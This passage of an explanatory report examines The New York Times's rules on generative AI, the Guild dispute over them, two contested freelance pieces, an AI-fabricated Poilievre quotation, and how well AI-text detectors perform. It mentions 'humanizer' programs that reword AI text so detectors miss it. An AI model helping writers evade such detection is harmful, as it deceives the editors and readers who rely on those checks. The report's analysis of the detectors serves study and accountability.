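As a result, the two sides were partly arguing about different questions. The signers said the standards were bad and Lacey said they didn't belong in a contract, and both could be right. Moving the word "ethically" into a contract would not make it clearer, but it would let an arbitrator decide what it means.

But Lacey's argument also has a weakness. Management can improve guidelines quickly, which is their main advantage. If the rules were unclear, he could have offered to clarify them that week without waiting for a contract. Neither Axios nor TheWrap reported such an offer.

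### What Aronow told Axios

The signers did not specify in the letter how they wanted the standards to change, but Aronow told Axios that the Guild wanted protections against AI use in performance reviews, clearer mandatory disclosure of AI use in the paper's journalism, and stronger protection for journalists' names, images and likenesses. He said management had rejected most of this but had proposed its own, broader standard on the last point.

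Axios later corrected its account of the first demand to say that the Guild wanted protections against AI use in performance reviews, not "against its use as an evaluation ...". The original wording would cover a manager marking a reporter down because she seldom opens Glean. The corrected wording better fits a manager having a chatbot read her articles and draft her evaluation, though Axios gave neither example. By the end of April, management had addressed the Guild's concerns about performance reviews, according to CJR's sources.

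Only one of Aronow's three demands, disclosure, corresponds to a charge in the published parts of the letter. It is also the only one that might have affected Preston's review, but only if the Times had to ask contributors about AI before publishing their work. A duty to disclose what the paper already knew would have made no difference, because in January the Times did not know about any use of AI in the review.

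On 16 April, after Lacey's note, Guild members carried newspapers stenciled in red with the words "REAL A.I. GUARDRAILS" into an all-company meeting.

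## What the Times's written AI rules say

The *Times* has at least three sets of written rules on generative AI. It publishes short principles on its website, gives staff more detailed internal guidance, and has a separate policy for freelancers that forbids most of what the staff guidance allows.

### The public principles

The Times adopted the principles on 14 March 2024. Deputy managing editor Sam Dolnick issued them with Zach Seward, the editorial director of AI initiatives. They were on the company's website by 17 May, and Conffab's *Principles for Using Generative A.I. in The Times's Newsroom* (2024) links to that site.

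The Times's AI rules have three headings. The first, on the paper's mission, contains no prohibitions. There the Times looks forward to translations, articles read aloud by software and "uses of generative A.I. we have yet to discover". The second, on human guidance, contains the firmest rules. Any use of generative AI in the newsroom "must begin with factual information vetted by our journalists", and editors must review it. The third, on transparency and ethics, includes the phrase "substantial use" without defining it.

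The Guild's letter criticized the word "ethically", but the sentence about vetted facts is harder to reconcile with what the Times does. That sentence covers "any use" of AI, yet reporters used an AI tool on millions of pages of the Epstein files that nobody at the paper had vetted. The sentence would make sense if it covered only text for publication, as when a tool summarizes an article that reporters have already checked.

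The rule that editors must review AI work is clearer, and the Times seems not to have followed it. In the summer of 2026, the paper began testing AI-generated search summaries. They drew only on Times journalism, according to *The New York Times tests AI-generated summaries inside its own site search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), so they started from vetted facts, but no editor approved the summaries themselves. Management could reply that the principles cover the newsroom and the opinion section, and that a search page belongs to neither. Because the principles are guidelines, management also decides whether that reply is good enough.

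On disclosure, the Times writes that it "should tell readers how our work was created". This half of the sentence sets no threshold, so taken literally it would require a note even on an article whose reporter had only used AI to search the archive. The Times has a general AI page for readers, which lists headlines, translation and data analysis among the paper's uses of AI, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *New York Times folds newsroom AI agents into one tool*. Readers of that page learn that AI helps with some headlines, but not which ones.

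### The guidance for staff

The internal guidance that Semafor reported in February 2025 was more practical. It listed approved tools, including Google's NotebookLM, which answers questions about documents the user uploads, and GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code. Staff could also use OpenAI's models, but only through the Times's business account and with the legal department's approval, not through ChatGPT. The Times warned that it could lose the legal right to protect its sources and notes if staff used some unapproved tools improperly.

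Joshua Benton found the list odd because the Times was suing both OpenAI and Microsoft, which owns GitHub. In Nieman Lab's *The New York Times will let reporters use AI tools* (2025), he pointed out that avoiding ChatGPT doesn't change the data OpenAI's models were trained on. Still, reporters can easily follow the list because they only have to check whether a tool is on it.

The Times also gave staff sample requests, including asking AI to tighten a paragraph, promote an article on Facebook, propose five headlines that would do well in search engines, or put a federal government report into plain language. Benton thought the suggested uses were mostly sound, except for a request to count mentions in episodes of the Times podcast *Hard Fork*, because language models were bad at counting.

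The Times told staff not to use AI to draft or significantly revise articles or to get around a paywall, and not to enter other people's copyrighted material into AI tools. Staff could publish AI-made images or video only to demonstrate the technology, and had to label them.

At a conference in 2025, Seward said that AI does not write articles at the Times, but that reporters may use it to draft accompanying copy such as headlines, according to Digiday's *Inside The New York Times’ AI newsroom strategy*. He tells staff to treat a language model's output with the suspicion they would show "a source you just met". He said the Times would never blame AI for an error, because "it's always on us".

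### What staff use

Some of the newsroom's tools produce or reword text. Echo, which the Times built, summarizes the paper's articles and briefings. Staff also have Google's Gemini, a general chatbot, and Glean, the assistant that management has promoted.

Most of the effort, however, has gone into research. Seward's team built a spreadsheet tool called Cheatsheet after a reporter obtained 500 hours of leaked Zoom recordings from an election interference group, shortly before the 2024 election. AI transcribed the recordings into five million words, and the reporter could then use semantic search, which looks for ideas rather than exact words. This helped because the group, as Seward put it, "wasn't so dumb" as to announce its plans in words anyone could search for. Another reporter used Cheatsheet to sort the results of web searches on 10,000 people who had registered for a tax break in Puerto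 Rico. The sorting wasn't fully accurate, but it showed her whom to call first.

The Manosphere Report is an automated email that uses language models to transcribe and summarize new episodes of about 80 podcasts, many of them by conservative young men. Andrew Deck of Nieman Lab described it in *How The New York Times uses a custom AI tool*. Deck calls the report one of the first signs that conservative media were turning against the Trump administration, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Seward told Deck that the report led directly to coverage.

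*Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented tool, which the Times used to search about three million pages of Epstein files that the Justice Department released on 30 January 2026. A reporter types a question, such as what the files contain about a certain person. A language model turns the question into searches of the files, the Times's archive and a feed of other outlets' headlines about Epstein. The tool then writes a report that cites the documents it found and lists what journalists have already published. From 9 February to mid-June, more than 100 journalists asked it 4,500 questions, and it contributed to at least 20 published stories.

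The Times told reporters not to trust the tool's statistics, to treat its reports as fallible, to check its findings against the cited documents, and to add their own reporting. These instructions are far clearer than the public principles, because a reporter knows whether she has opened the cited document.

But checking what a tool found does not show what it missed, so a reporter could follow every instruction and still never see a relevant page. In a sample search that Nguyen and colleagues print, the tool leaves out pages that a filter has flagged as duplicates. When they later tested the filter on 400 sampled pairs of pages, they estimated that only about 28 percent of the pages it flagged were true duplicates. Many of the others resembled an earlier page in a way that could interest a journalist, such as copies of the same form with different dates.

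In late July 2026 the Times combined several of these functions in one tool, News Agent, which also checks copy against the stylebook and drafts requests for government records. Journalists must complete training in legal standards before using it, according to Abu-Fadel. Abu-Fadel's article carries a notice that AI drafted it and editors revised it.

### The freelancers' policy and the email of May 2026

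Freelancers work under the *Newsroom and Opinion Policy on Freelancers' Use of Generative A.I. Tools*. Standards editor Susan Wessling emailed all of them about it on a Tuesday in May 2026, evidently 12 May, since Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026) covered the email the next day. About a week earlier, the Times had corrected an AI-invented quotation in a staff member's article.

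According to the text that Pugliese published, Wessling told freelancers not to submit anything that generative AI had "generated, modified or enhanced", or anything they had entered into such a tool, even if the tool had changed nothing. This applied to notes and drafts for Times work as well as finished articles. Freelancers also could not enter anyone else's copyrighted material into these tools.

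She allowed two exceptions. Freelancers may use AI for "high-level brainstorming" if they don't enter any of this material, and they may use the tools to report on them if they get written approval first. Dupré reports that the policy names ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, several image generators, and "AI-powered search products like Google AI Overviews". AI Overviews are the summaries that Google often puts above its search results, so freelancers who search Google can hardly avoid seeing them.

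The Times told Dupré that staff have their own guidelines and approved tools, which might not have been clear from Wessling's email alone. Wessling wrote that readers "do not distinguish between freelancers and staff journalists", so the paper expects the same standards of both as far as possible. Pugliese concluded that freelancers were under the same restrictions as staff, which is an understandable reading but wrong on AI.

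It is unclear whether the policy existed when Preston filed his review, probably in December 2025. The phrase "periodic reminder" does not establish that it did, because Wessling was reminding freelancers of the paper's ethics rules in general, including those on free travel and social media. She also wanted to make sure they knew of the "formalized" AI policy, which sounds more like an introduction and could mean that the Times had only recently written down an older expectation. The list of tools shows only that the version Dupré quotes is no older than May 2024, when Google launched AI Overviews.

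The policy may well have been in force in December, but there is no public proof. A date on the document might settle the question. *The Wall Street Journal* puts a "last updated" date on every version of its AI guidelines, according to CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026), and Poynter's newsroom policy template (2024) has a blank for one near the top.

### Four requests to a chatbot

Four ordinary requests show how clear the rules are in practice. The answers for staff are based on the February 2025 guidance, which the Times may have since revised.

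| Request | Freelancer | Staff reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy my paragraph | No | Yes, up to an undefined limit |
| Summarize this speech | No | Usually, but copyright may prevent it |
| Suggest a headline | Not from a draft; otherwise unclear | Yes |
| Find stories in these files | No | Yes, with checks and a suitable tool |

A freelancer breaks the policy as soon as she pastes her paragraph into ChatGPT to have it tidied. The only real doubt is about software that isn't obviously a chatbot. If her word processor suggests rephrasing a clause as she types, she may not know whether it uses generative AI.

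The Times allows staff reporters to ask AI, "Can you revise this paragraph to make it tighter?", which is one of its sample prompts. But they may not have AI significantly revise an article. If a reporter used that prompt on each of her article's 20 paragraphs, AI would have revised the whole article, and she would have trouble saying at which paragraph she broke the rule. The reworded sentences would also count as AI-generated, although Seward said that AI doesn't write articles at the Times.

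The freelancer may not enter the speech transcript into an AI tool, even just to decide whether to read it all, because she needs the speech for her work.

If the ban on entering copyrighted material into AI tools means what it seems to, a staff reporter may have AI summarize a speech by the president but usually not one by a chief executive. A speech that the president gives as part of his job is free of copyright. A chief executive's prepared remarks usually aren't, and Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" is still under copyright. Few reporters on deadline are likely to draw that distinction, and the Times probably doesn't want them to. Its sample requests don't cover such cases, because they involve texts that the Times owns (the reporter's own paragraph, Times articles and podcasts) or that nobody owns (a Shakespeare play and a federal report).

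Asking for a headline is the one request a freelancer might be allowed to make. She can't paste in her draft, but she could give the AI its topic, such as keeping bees in a city, and ask for headlines, which resembles brainstorming. She couldn't submit any of the suggestions, because AI would have generated them. She might be able to use them to think of her own, although the policy also forbids using AI "to help you write any part of a story".

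The rules explicitly allow staff to use AI to suggest headlines. Once the Times has accepted the freelance essay on bees, an editor can apparently ask an approved tool for five headlines and have Echo condense the essay, even though the writer had to submit a "product of human creativity and craft".

The rules for freelancers and staff differ most on using AI to find stories in a pile of documents. A freelance investigator with 10,000 pages of court records is not allowed to upload them to NotebookLM. She has to read them or search for keywords, while a staff reporter with the same records can use tools like the one for the Epstein files. The freelance policy concerns generative tools, so semantic search software that finds passages without writing anything might be allowed, but she would need to ask an editor.

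Leaked files pose a difficulty for staff reporters. The Times specifically warned staff against entering confidential information from sources into AI tools, yet Cheatsheet grew out of leaked recordings, and Abu-Fadel reports that Seward's team has adapted the Epstein tool for confidential records from Cornell University. The warning must therefore have exceptions for certain tools or for projects that the AI team supervises. A reporter who receives a leak would do well to check with someone before uploading it.

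The Guild's charge of vagueness is therefore weak against the freelancers' policy, which is strict and mostly clear, but partly right about the staff guidance. A staff reporter can usually tell whether a single request to an AI tool is allowed, but not how much AI use in one article is too much or when to tell readers about it.

### Strict rules for freelancers, judgment for staff

The Times has good reasons to trust its staff with more AI use than freelancers. It chooses the staff's tools, negotiates the terms on which those tools handle confidential material, and trains the people who use them. By the time of his 2025 talk, Seward's team had spoken to 1,700 of the newsroom's 2,000 people. Freelancers use their own accounts, often work for several publications, and may file once a year. A flat ban is also easier to remember than a limit on "significant" revision, and Preston's case shows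 how a request for tidying can turn into a request for new sentences.

The ban has two serious weaknesses, however. One is that its breadth discourages honesty. Asking a chatbot about a comma breaks the policy, as does having it write a conclusion. A writer who only asked about a comma therefore has a reason to say no if an editor asks whether she used AI.

The other is that people can break a clear rule without knowing it. In November 2026 the Times told contributing photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 on assignments, because its AI features could affect pictures without the photographers noticing, according to Editor & Publisher's *New York Times tells photographers to avoid latest Photoshop over AI concerns*. *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins* (Brinsa, 2026) gives Photoshop's Remove tool as an example, because in automatic mode the software determines whether to use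 generative AI on each part of a picture. Brinsa thinks the Times was right to ban a version of the program, since a photographer can check a version number in seconds but can't always recognize generative AI. Writers may soon need a similar rule, as more of their software rewrites text automatically.

The staff rules don't always prevent mistakes either, as the invented quotation showed. After a run of mistakes, the Times reminded freelancers of their AI ban, though a staff member had made the most recent one.

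Published advice on newsroom AI rules supports some of what the Times does. Anika Collier Navaroli, who directs a center for journalism ethics at Columbia, told CJR that organizations often need a policy for the public and more detailed internal rules. The Times has both, in its principles and its staff guidance. A ban on AI writing is also normal, since most newsrooms with AI policies have one.

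The Times's policy for freelancers is stricter than the practice some other newsrooms follow for their own journalists. Axios does not create text with generative AI, but its reporters have an AI tool that suggests how to sharpen sentences and fix grammar. Times freelancers may not use such a tool. Tav Klitgaard, who runs the Danish publication Zetland, would object to the policy's approach because he prefers principles to rules and lists of dos and don'ts, which he says "quickly become outdated". The Photoshop episode supports his view. But the Guild's complaint about "ethically" shows the drawback of principles, which last longer partly because they leave more undecided.

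Training seems to matter more than either. Reuters requires everyone to take an updated AI course each year, and CJR advises newsrooms to train contributors as well as staff. A mass email linking to a policy is a poor substitute, particularly for a writer as rushed as Preston was.

Nearly everyone CJR interviewed wanted to keep revising their rules, which is also Marc Lacey's argument against putting them in a contract. But most of those interviewed were editors and executives, who would do the revising. Wisconsin Watch, a nonprofit newsroom, is instead drafting its AI policy through a committee on which the union and management have equal representation. Its reporters had become concerned after another newspaper in the state fired a journalist over an article with AI-invented material.

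## Two more disputed articles: a personal essay and an invented quotation

On 22 March 2026, eight days before the *Times* added its editors' note to Preston's review, Becky Tuch of Lit Mag News publicly accused another of the paper's freelancers of using AI. She posted part of an essay by the Canadian writer Kate Gilgan about losing custody of her young son because of her alcoholism. The essay had appeared in "Modern Love", the paper's column of personal essays about relationships, though accounts differ on whether it came out in October or November 2025.

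Tuch had only the style of Gilgan's passage to go on, whereas the reader who wrote to the Times about Preston could point to Kent's review. Gilgan described her son's feelings toward her as "Not hate. Not anger. Just the flat finality of a heart" that had worn itself out. Tuch wrote that she didn't want to accuse anyone falsely, but that the passage "reads EXACTLY like AI slop", according to Dupré's *New York Times Accused of Running AI-Generated Article*.

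Chatbots often produce this pattern, rejecting a description or two before settling on another. But people used it long before chatbots existed, and an editor may also have influenced the wording. The writer Ann Bauer, who had been edited by the column's longtime editor, commented that the passage could be AI but sounded to her like his editing.

### What the detectors returned and what Gilgan said

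Chakrabarty, a computer science professor at Stony Brook University, ran the whole essay through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, which estimates how likely a text is to have come from AI. It estimated that AI had generated more than 60 percent of the essay. Vauhini Vara then tried four other detectors for The Atlantic's *How AI Is Creeping Into The New York Times*. Two flagged 30 percent of the essay, one found no AI, and one indicated possible AI use but gave no percentage.

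In a statement to Vara, which Livingstone reprinted in *AI in The New York Times “Modern Love” Column*, Gilgan said she had used ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for "inspiration and guidance and correction", but had not copied and pasted anything from them. She gave Dupré a fuller account in *We Talked to a Writer Accused of Publishing An AI-Generated Essay*. The essay grew out of an unpublished novel about the same events, and she hoped it would help her find a publisher for the book. She asked chatbots to collect online advice about getting into "Modern Love", then used them as a "first reader" for draft after draft. When one recommended a tight story arc, she rearranged the essay. She also asked them whether she sounded histrionic, or was just making a case against her ex-husband.

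All of this is AI-assisted writing. But Gilgan also compared the chatbots to a human editor, who might rephrase a sentence or two and swap in some synonyms, and she added that "it was the same with this". Taken literally, this means chatbots reworded some of her sentences. That wouldn't contradict her denial of copying and pasting, since she could have typed the new wording herself, but those sentences would still be AI-generated. She may have meant only that the chatbots advised her as an editor would.

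Livingstone, who writes personal essays, would object in either case. She thinks a memoirist's first version of events is usually too neat, and that the writer finds a truer one by struggling through more drafts, while a chatbot helps polish the neat one. Livingstone found the essay strongest in specific details that no chatbot could have supplied, such as the "Franklin the Turtle" books Gilgan read to her son. This is a good argument about how to write memoir, but it doesn't settle what the Times owed its readers.

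It is also unclear whether Gilgan broke a rule. The freelancers' policy that the Times restated in May would have prohibited almost everything she described, except perhaps asking for general advice about the column. But when Dupré asked about the essay in March, the Times pointed her to its AI policy and its ethics handbook, which calls for disclosure of "substantial use". Dupré does not report that the paper mentioned a ban on AI for freelancers, though that would have been the obvious rule to cite. This is weak evidence that the ban did not yet exist, or that few people at the paper had it in mind.

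### Why five detectors disagreed

Developers train most detectors on examples. Pangram's model learned from a huge number of texts by people and by chatbots, including pairs such as a magazine's book review and a chatbot's imitation of it, according to The Atlantic's *America Has a Pangram Problem*. Both reviews are about the same book, so the program has to tell them apart by patterns in the wording. It then calculates how closely the patterns in a new text resemble those in the AI examples.

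Anyone can compare Preston's paragraph with Kent's and see the match. A detector does not look for a source, so its score gives readers no matching text to check. Better evidence would be a watermark, a hidden signal that an AI company builds into its model's text and that a separate tool can check for with the company's secret key (Fortune, 2025). Claude now adds one, according to CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026), but Gilgan used five chatbots and published her essay months earlier.

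Some of the disagreement over her essay may come from confusion about what the numbers mean. Pangram's 60 percent was the share of the essay that it attributed to AI, not a 60 percent chance that Gilgan had used AI. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer complains that many people confuse the two and read "100% AI" as complete certainty. GPTZero, another commercial detector, estimates separate probabilities that a text is AI-written, human or mixed, and assigns the most likely label.

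Detectors also need a cutoff, the score above which a text counts as AI-generated. A low cutoff catches more AI text but also mislabels more human writing. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, calculated the cutoff at which each detector best separated human from AI text. For blog posts, their closest category to a personal essay, it was about 0.01 for Originality.ai, 0.13 for Pangram and 1.00 for GPTZero. At those cutoffs, a post that scored 0.5 on all three would count as AI-generated on Originality.ai and Pangram but human on GPTZero. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and found that Originality.ai leaned toward labeling text AI-generated, so it caught more AI text but also mislabeled more human writing.

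Detectors also do worse on text unlike their training examples, which go out of date as new chatbots appear. Gilgan's essay was unusually difficult in this respect. She says she wrote it herself and revised it with advice from several chatbots, and a newspaper editor presumably worked on it afterward. Few training examples are likely to have been produced that way.

### How often detectors accuse human writers

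AI detectors earned a bad reputation early. In 2023, ZeroGPT classified the US Constitution as AI-written. The best detectors have improved greatly since then, at least on text written entirely by a person or entirely by AI.

To measure false alarms, researchers need texts that nobody could have written with a chatbot, so they mostly use old ones. Jabarian and Imas used passages from before 2020. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, tested personal essays that applicants had sent to a public policy master's program before ChatGPT could have helped them. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015, and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used human texts from a public benchmark for testing detectors. They found these false-alarm rates:

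| Test | Human-written texts | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 200 blog posts | 0% | 0.5% |
| Jabarian and Imas | 300 news articles | under 0.1% | 1% |
| Isley and colleagues | Applicants' essays, at least five each | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts | 0% | 0% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 texts | 0% | 0% |

The figures for applicants are the share with at least one flagged essay, so the rate per essay was lower. Jabarian and Imas chose cutoffs that suited their own sample, so every detector looks somewhat better than it would in ordinary use. Even so, RoBERTa, the free detector they tested, wrongly flagged about 65 percent of the blog posts. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows which program produced it.

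These low rates don't apply to Gilgan's essay, because they cover only texts that a detector labeled as AI-written overall. When Isley and colleagues also counted "mixed" and less confident labels, GPTZero's false-alarm rate per essay rose about tenfold. Pangram's also rose sharply when they included "mixed" labels. Scores of 30 or 60 percent fall in this middle range, where the detectors are much less reliable.

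AI-edited text causes a different problem. Karr and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of human-written abstracts. Pangram then flagged 64 percent of the older abstracts and 80 percent of more recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 percent. The detectors were right that AI had affected the wording, because the researchers had told Gemini to make at least some changes. Karr and colleagues see a risk of false accusation because some institutions allow such editing. An accuser would be wrong to conclude that AI had also supplied the ideas. Pangram flagged about 97 percent of the abstracts that Gemini wrote from scratch, so a flag alone can't show whether AI edited a person's draft or wrote the whole text.

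Writers who want to hide their use of AI usually can. Karr and colleagues put the AI-written and AI-edited abstracts through a "humanizer", a program that rewords text to evade detection, and both detectors then flagged fewer than 4 percent of them. When The Atlantic tested another humanizer against Pangram, the text evaded detection every time. A detector's verdict of "human" is therefore much weaker evidence than a verdict of "AI".

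Results can also change from one scan to the next. Requarth (2026) recounts in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* that James Taranto of *The Wall Street Journal* ran Pangram on three of his paper's op-eds that researchers had flagged with it. Pangram rated one entirely human, one 44 percent AI and one entirely AI. The woman who wrote the op-ed rated entirely AI said she had sometimes pasted AI-edited text into her drafts, while the man who wrote the one rated 44 percent AI said he didn't use AI at all. Requarth's article originally attacked Pangram, but he later added a correction saying that the tool was quite accurate on fully AI-generated text. He still objects to using it to accuse individuals.

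### What an editor can conclude from a score

A high score from a good detector on a full-length article is a sound reason to question the writer, but it isn't enough to justify punishment. Pangram's developers wrote in a 2024 technical report that they strongly discouraged using the detector as the "sole arbiter" in plagiarism cases.

Pangram claims about one false alarm in 10,000 texts. At that rate, a newspaper that scanned 10,000 human-written articles a year could expect to accuse one writer falsely, or 100 at the 1 percent rate that Jabarian and Imas found for GPTZero on news. The risk is probably higher for an essay like Gilgan's. Researchers measure false alarms on ordinary texts, but Tuch picked this one because it sounded like a chatbot. A person who naturally writes that way is more likely than most to set off a detector, so a high score is weaker support for a reader's suspicion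 than it seems.

Reporters learned most of what is known about Gilgan's use of AI by asking her. She readily described it, as Preston did when the Times questioned him. An editor who needed to know more could ask for her earlier drafts and chatbot conversations, which would show whether she took whole sentences or only suggestions. Karr and colleagues recommend that universities use similar evidence.

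The newspaper would still have to decide how much the answer matters. Semafor reported that when the investor Stanley Druckenmiller used AI for an op-ed in The Wall Street Journal, the Journal's opinion editor defended him and said it mattered more whether an essay reflected its author's genuine opinion. Gilgan's essay would probably meet that standard, because the experience was hers and, by her account, so were the ideas, but it would violate the Times's policy for freelancers.

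Editors can expect more complaints of this kind. Substack, the newsletter platform, formed a partnership with Pangram in 2026 that lets readers scan its posts. In August the Times itself ran a review, *I Tested a Popular A.I. Slop Detector. It Felt Empowering* (2026), which found that Pangram excelled at distinguishing chatbot writing from human writing.

### The words that Poilievre didn't say

Anyone could check the other disputed article without a detector, by comparing the suspect words with the speech they supposedly came from. On 14 April 2026, a week after the Guild's letter, the Times published a report by its Canada bureau chief, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, on how Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had secured a majority government. She quoted the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, on members of his party who had switched to Carney's Liberals. He had supposedly said in a March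 speech that "if these turncoats have any shred of integrity left", they should resign that night and run in by-elections the next day.

On 15 April, a reader named Iris replied on the social network Bluesky to the reporter's post about the article. She couldn't find the remark in Poilievre's March speeches and asked where it came from, according to Cyca (2026), in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. The article also ran in print on page A7, as Pixel Envy noted in *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. The Times corrected the article on 1 May, 17 days after publication.

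In the correction, which Willison (2026) reproduced, the paper described the remark as an AI-generated summary of Poilievre's views that AI had "rendered as a quotation", and said the reporter should have "checked the accuracy" of the tool's answer. The paper replaced the invented quotation with a passage from a speech Poilievre gave in April, in which he said that constituents should be able to petition to remove a member who switches parties. He did not call anyone a turncoat in that speech. The invented remark was more insulting than the real one and made a different demand.

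A Times spokesperson told Cyca that the reporter had used AI to find Poilievre's most recent public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech, along with what looked like transcribed quotations from it. This kind of error is particularly misleading because a link makes the words beside it look sourced. A language model can produce a plausible sentence in a politician's style whether or not he said it, so only the recording could show whether Poilievre had said these words. The Times told reporters using its Epstein tool to check the tool's findings against the cited documents, and the equivalent check here was to watch the video.

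The spokesperson would not tell Cyca which tool the reporter had used, or whether the Times allows AI-generated text in articles if someone checks it for errors. The spokesperson said the correction took so long because the reporter did not use Bluesky regularly. That explains how she could have missed the reply, but it is a poor explanation for the newspaper's delay, since readers' complaints are one of the main ways it learns of such errors.

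### Which of the Guild's charges the articles support

Gilgan's essay is mainly relevant to disclosure, and it fits the Guild's charge better than Preston's review does. Before the Guild sent its letter, Gilgan had described her use of chatbots to The Atlantic, so the Times could have added a note to the essay by then. Dupré's interview with her, published in April, does not mention one.

One essay can't show that the Times "often" fails to disclose AI use, and some readers may not care that a chatbot recommended a tighter story arc. The Times owed them a note only if Gilgan's use of AI was "substantial", and two careful editors could read her account and disagree about whether it was. So the essay also supports the Guild's complaint that the public standards are open to interpretation.

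The Poilievre article barely supports that complaint, because the reporter broke a clear rule. Reporters have to make sure that the person quoted said the words in quotation marks, whether those words come from a chatbot, a press release or their own notes.

The article is more useful as evidence for the charge that the Times puts the burden of AI on writers and editors instead of company leaders. Seward had said the Times would always take the blame for AI's mistakes, but the correction blamed the reporter alone. It did not mention the editors who were supposed to review her work, or the managers who have encouraged the newsroom to use AI for research.

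Management could fairly reply that a bureau chief is a senior journalist, that checking quotations is a basic part of her job, and that the correction was unusually frank about what went wrong. How far the company shares the blame depends partly on which tool she used, which the Times won't disclose. If the Times had approved and promoted it, managers chose a tool that can present invented words as a transcript. If the tool was unapproved, she may have broken a second rule.

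CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) describes a case at the *Sacramento Bee* in which the burden on reporters was clearer. The Bee's owner, McClatchy, uses an AI tool to turn its reporters' articles into new versions for different audiences. In April 2026 one version mixed up the accounts of women who had accused the politician Eric Swalwell of harming them. The reporters whose work it was based on had reviewed it, as company policy required, and missed the mistake. The company had chosen to generate the text, but the reporters had to check it for an error they would not have made themselves. At the Times, as far as is known, the reporter decided for herself to ask an AI tool for the quotation.

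Pixel Envy asked why the Times couldn't afford an editor to double-check quotations. Daily newspapers rarely have time to verify every quotation, and an opposition leader's insult about defectors would not have looked suspicious. An editor who knew the words came from an AI tool would have had a specific reason to ask for the video. A rule requiring reporters to tell their editors about such quotations would have had a reasonable chance of preventing the error, and reporters and editors would have shared the job of checking.

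The consequences also seem to have differed between freelancers and staff. The Times dropped Preston, but had announced no penalty for its bureau chief by the time Cyca wrote about the case. Cyca argues that newspapers can easily show they have standards by firing "disposable" freelancers, while a bureau chief sets the example for the journalists who report to her. She compares the invented quotation to the fabrications of Jayson Blair, who left the Times in 2003. The comparison is harsh, because Blair knew he was making things up, and nothing suggests that Stevis-Gridneff did. But the paper's 2004 handbook condemned false information that a writer supplies "recklessly" as well as knowingly, and printing a chatbot's transcript without opening the video could count as reckless. Gilgan, a freelancer like Preston, does not appear to have faced any penalty either, so employment status can't be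 the whole explanation.

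## Whether AI use costs a newspaper its readers' trust

Three disputed articles are very few for a newspaper that publishes thousands a year. The letter's signers claimed much more broadly that readers "lose trust in what we do" whenever AI-generated work appears in the *Times*. How much that matters depends partly on how many other such articles have gone unnoticed.

### How much AI-generated text newspapers publish

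For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,507 articles from the websites of 1,528 American newspapers through Pangram, one of the detectors that flagged Gilgan's essay. They collected the articles between 15 June and 15 September 2025, mostly by checking each paper's news feed about twice a week and downloading up to 50 recent articles. Pangram labeled 5.2 percent of the articles AI-generated and 3.9 percent "mixed", meaning that some passages looked like AI and others looked human. The researchers count both groups, about 9 percent of the articles, as "AI use".

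Individual papers differ widely from that average. Pangram flagged 9.3 percent of articles at papers that print fewer than 100,000 copies, but only 1.7 percent at larger ones. Half of the smaller papers had rates below 3 percent, but a minority with very high rates pulled the average up. The chains Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media had rates above 15 percent, while Hearst's was below 1 percent.

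The researchers also compared opinion pieces with news articles at the Times, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* in the same summer. Pangram flagged opinion pieces 6.4 times as often, but the figures for the Times alone look quite different:

| Newspaper | Opinion pieces flagged | News articles flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 2.94% | 1.80% | 1.6 |
| The Wall Street Journal | 4.99% | 0.74% | 6.8 |
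| The Washington Post | 5.51% | 0.55% | 10.1 |
| All three | 4.56% | 0.71% | 6.4 |

The Times had the lowest rate for opinion and the highest for news, so the figure of 6.4 mostly describes the other two papers. But the Times's news rate of 1.8 percent is based on very few articles. The combined news rate is so close to the rates at the Post and the Journal that the Times could have supplied at most about one in seven of the roughly 10,000 articles in the comparison, which means at most about 25 flagged articles.

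Most people behind the flagged opinion pieces were occasional contributors, such as politicians, executives and scientists. Veteran columnists were flagged at rates below 0.5 percent. AI-generated text in the opinion pages therefore seems to come mainly from outsiders, as it did in Preston's review. The flagged news articles are more awkward for the Times, because its own staff write most of its news and Seward had said that AI does not write its articles.

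### What it means to rely on one detector

All these figures depend on Pangram, which two of the paper's authors, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, developed. But the researchers tested it on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when almost nobody could have used ChatGPT, and it flagged five. That false-alarm rate, 0.1 percent, is too low to explain the 9 percent rate across the country or the much lower rates at the Times.

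The other test was less reassuring. Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated and 500 that it had labeled human. GPTZero classified 108 of the AI-labeled articles as human and 10 of the human-labeled articles as AI. The researchers think the two detectors probably treat mixed text differently. If GPTZero was right every time, people wrote more than a fifth of the articles that Pangram called AI-generated. That matters a great deal to anyone accused over a single article, but less for the national total. Pangram labeled far more articles human than AI-generated, so adding 2 percent of the human group to the total would more than offset the articles removed from the AI group.

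A bigger problem is that Pangram labeled about 86 percent of the flagged opinion pieces at the three papers "mixed" and can't determine what AI contributed to them. The writer may have had a chatbot draft half the piece, had it smooth two paragraphs, or only quoted it. One Times essay labeled mixed is a therapist's account of how effective ChatGPT is, a subject likely to involve quoting it. The Times also lets its staff ask AI to tighten a paragraph, so some of its flagged news articles may have been written within the rules.

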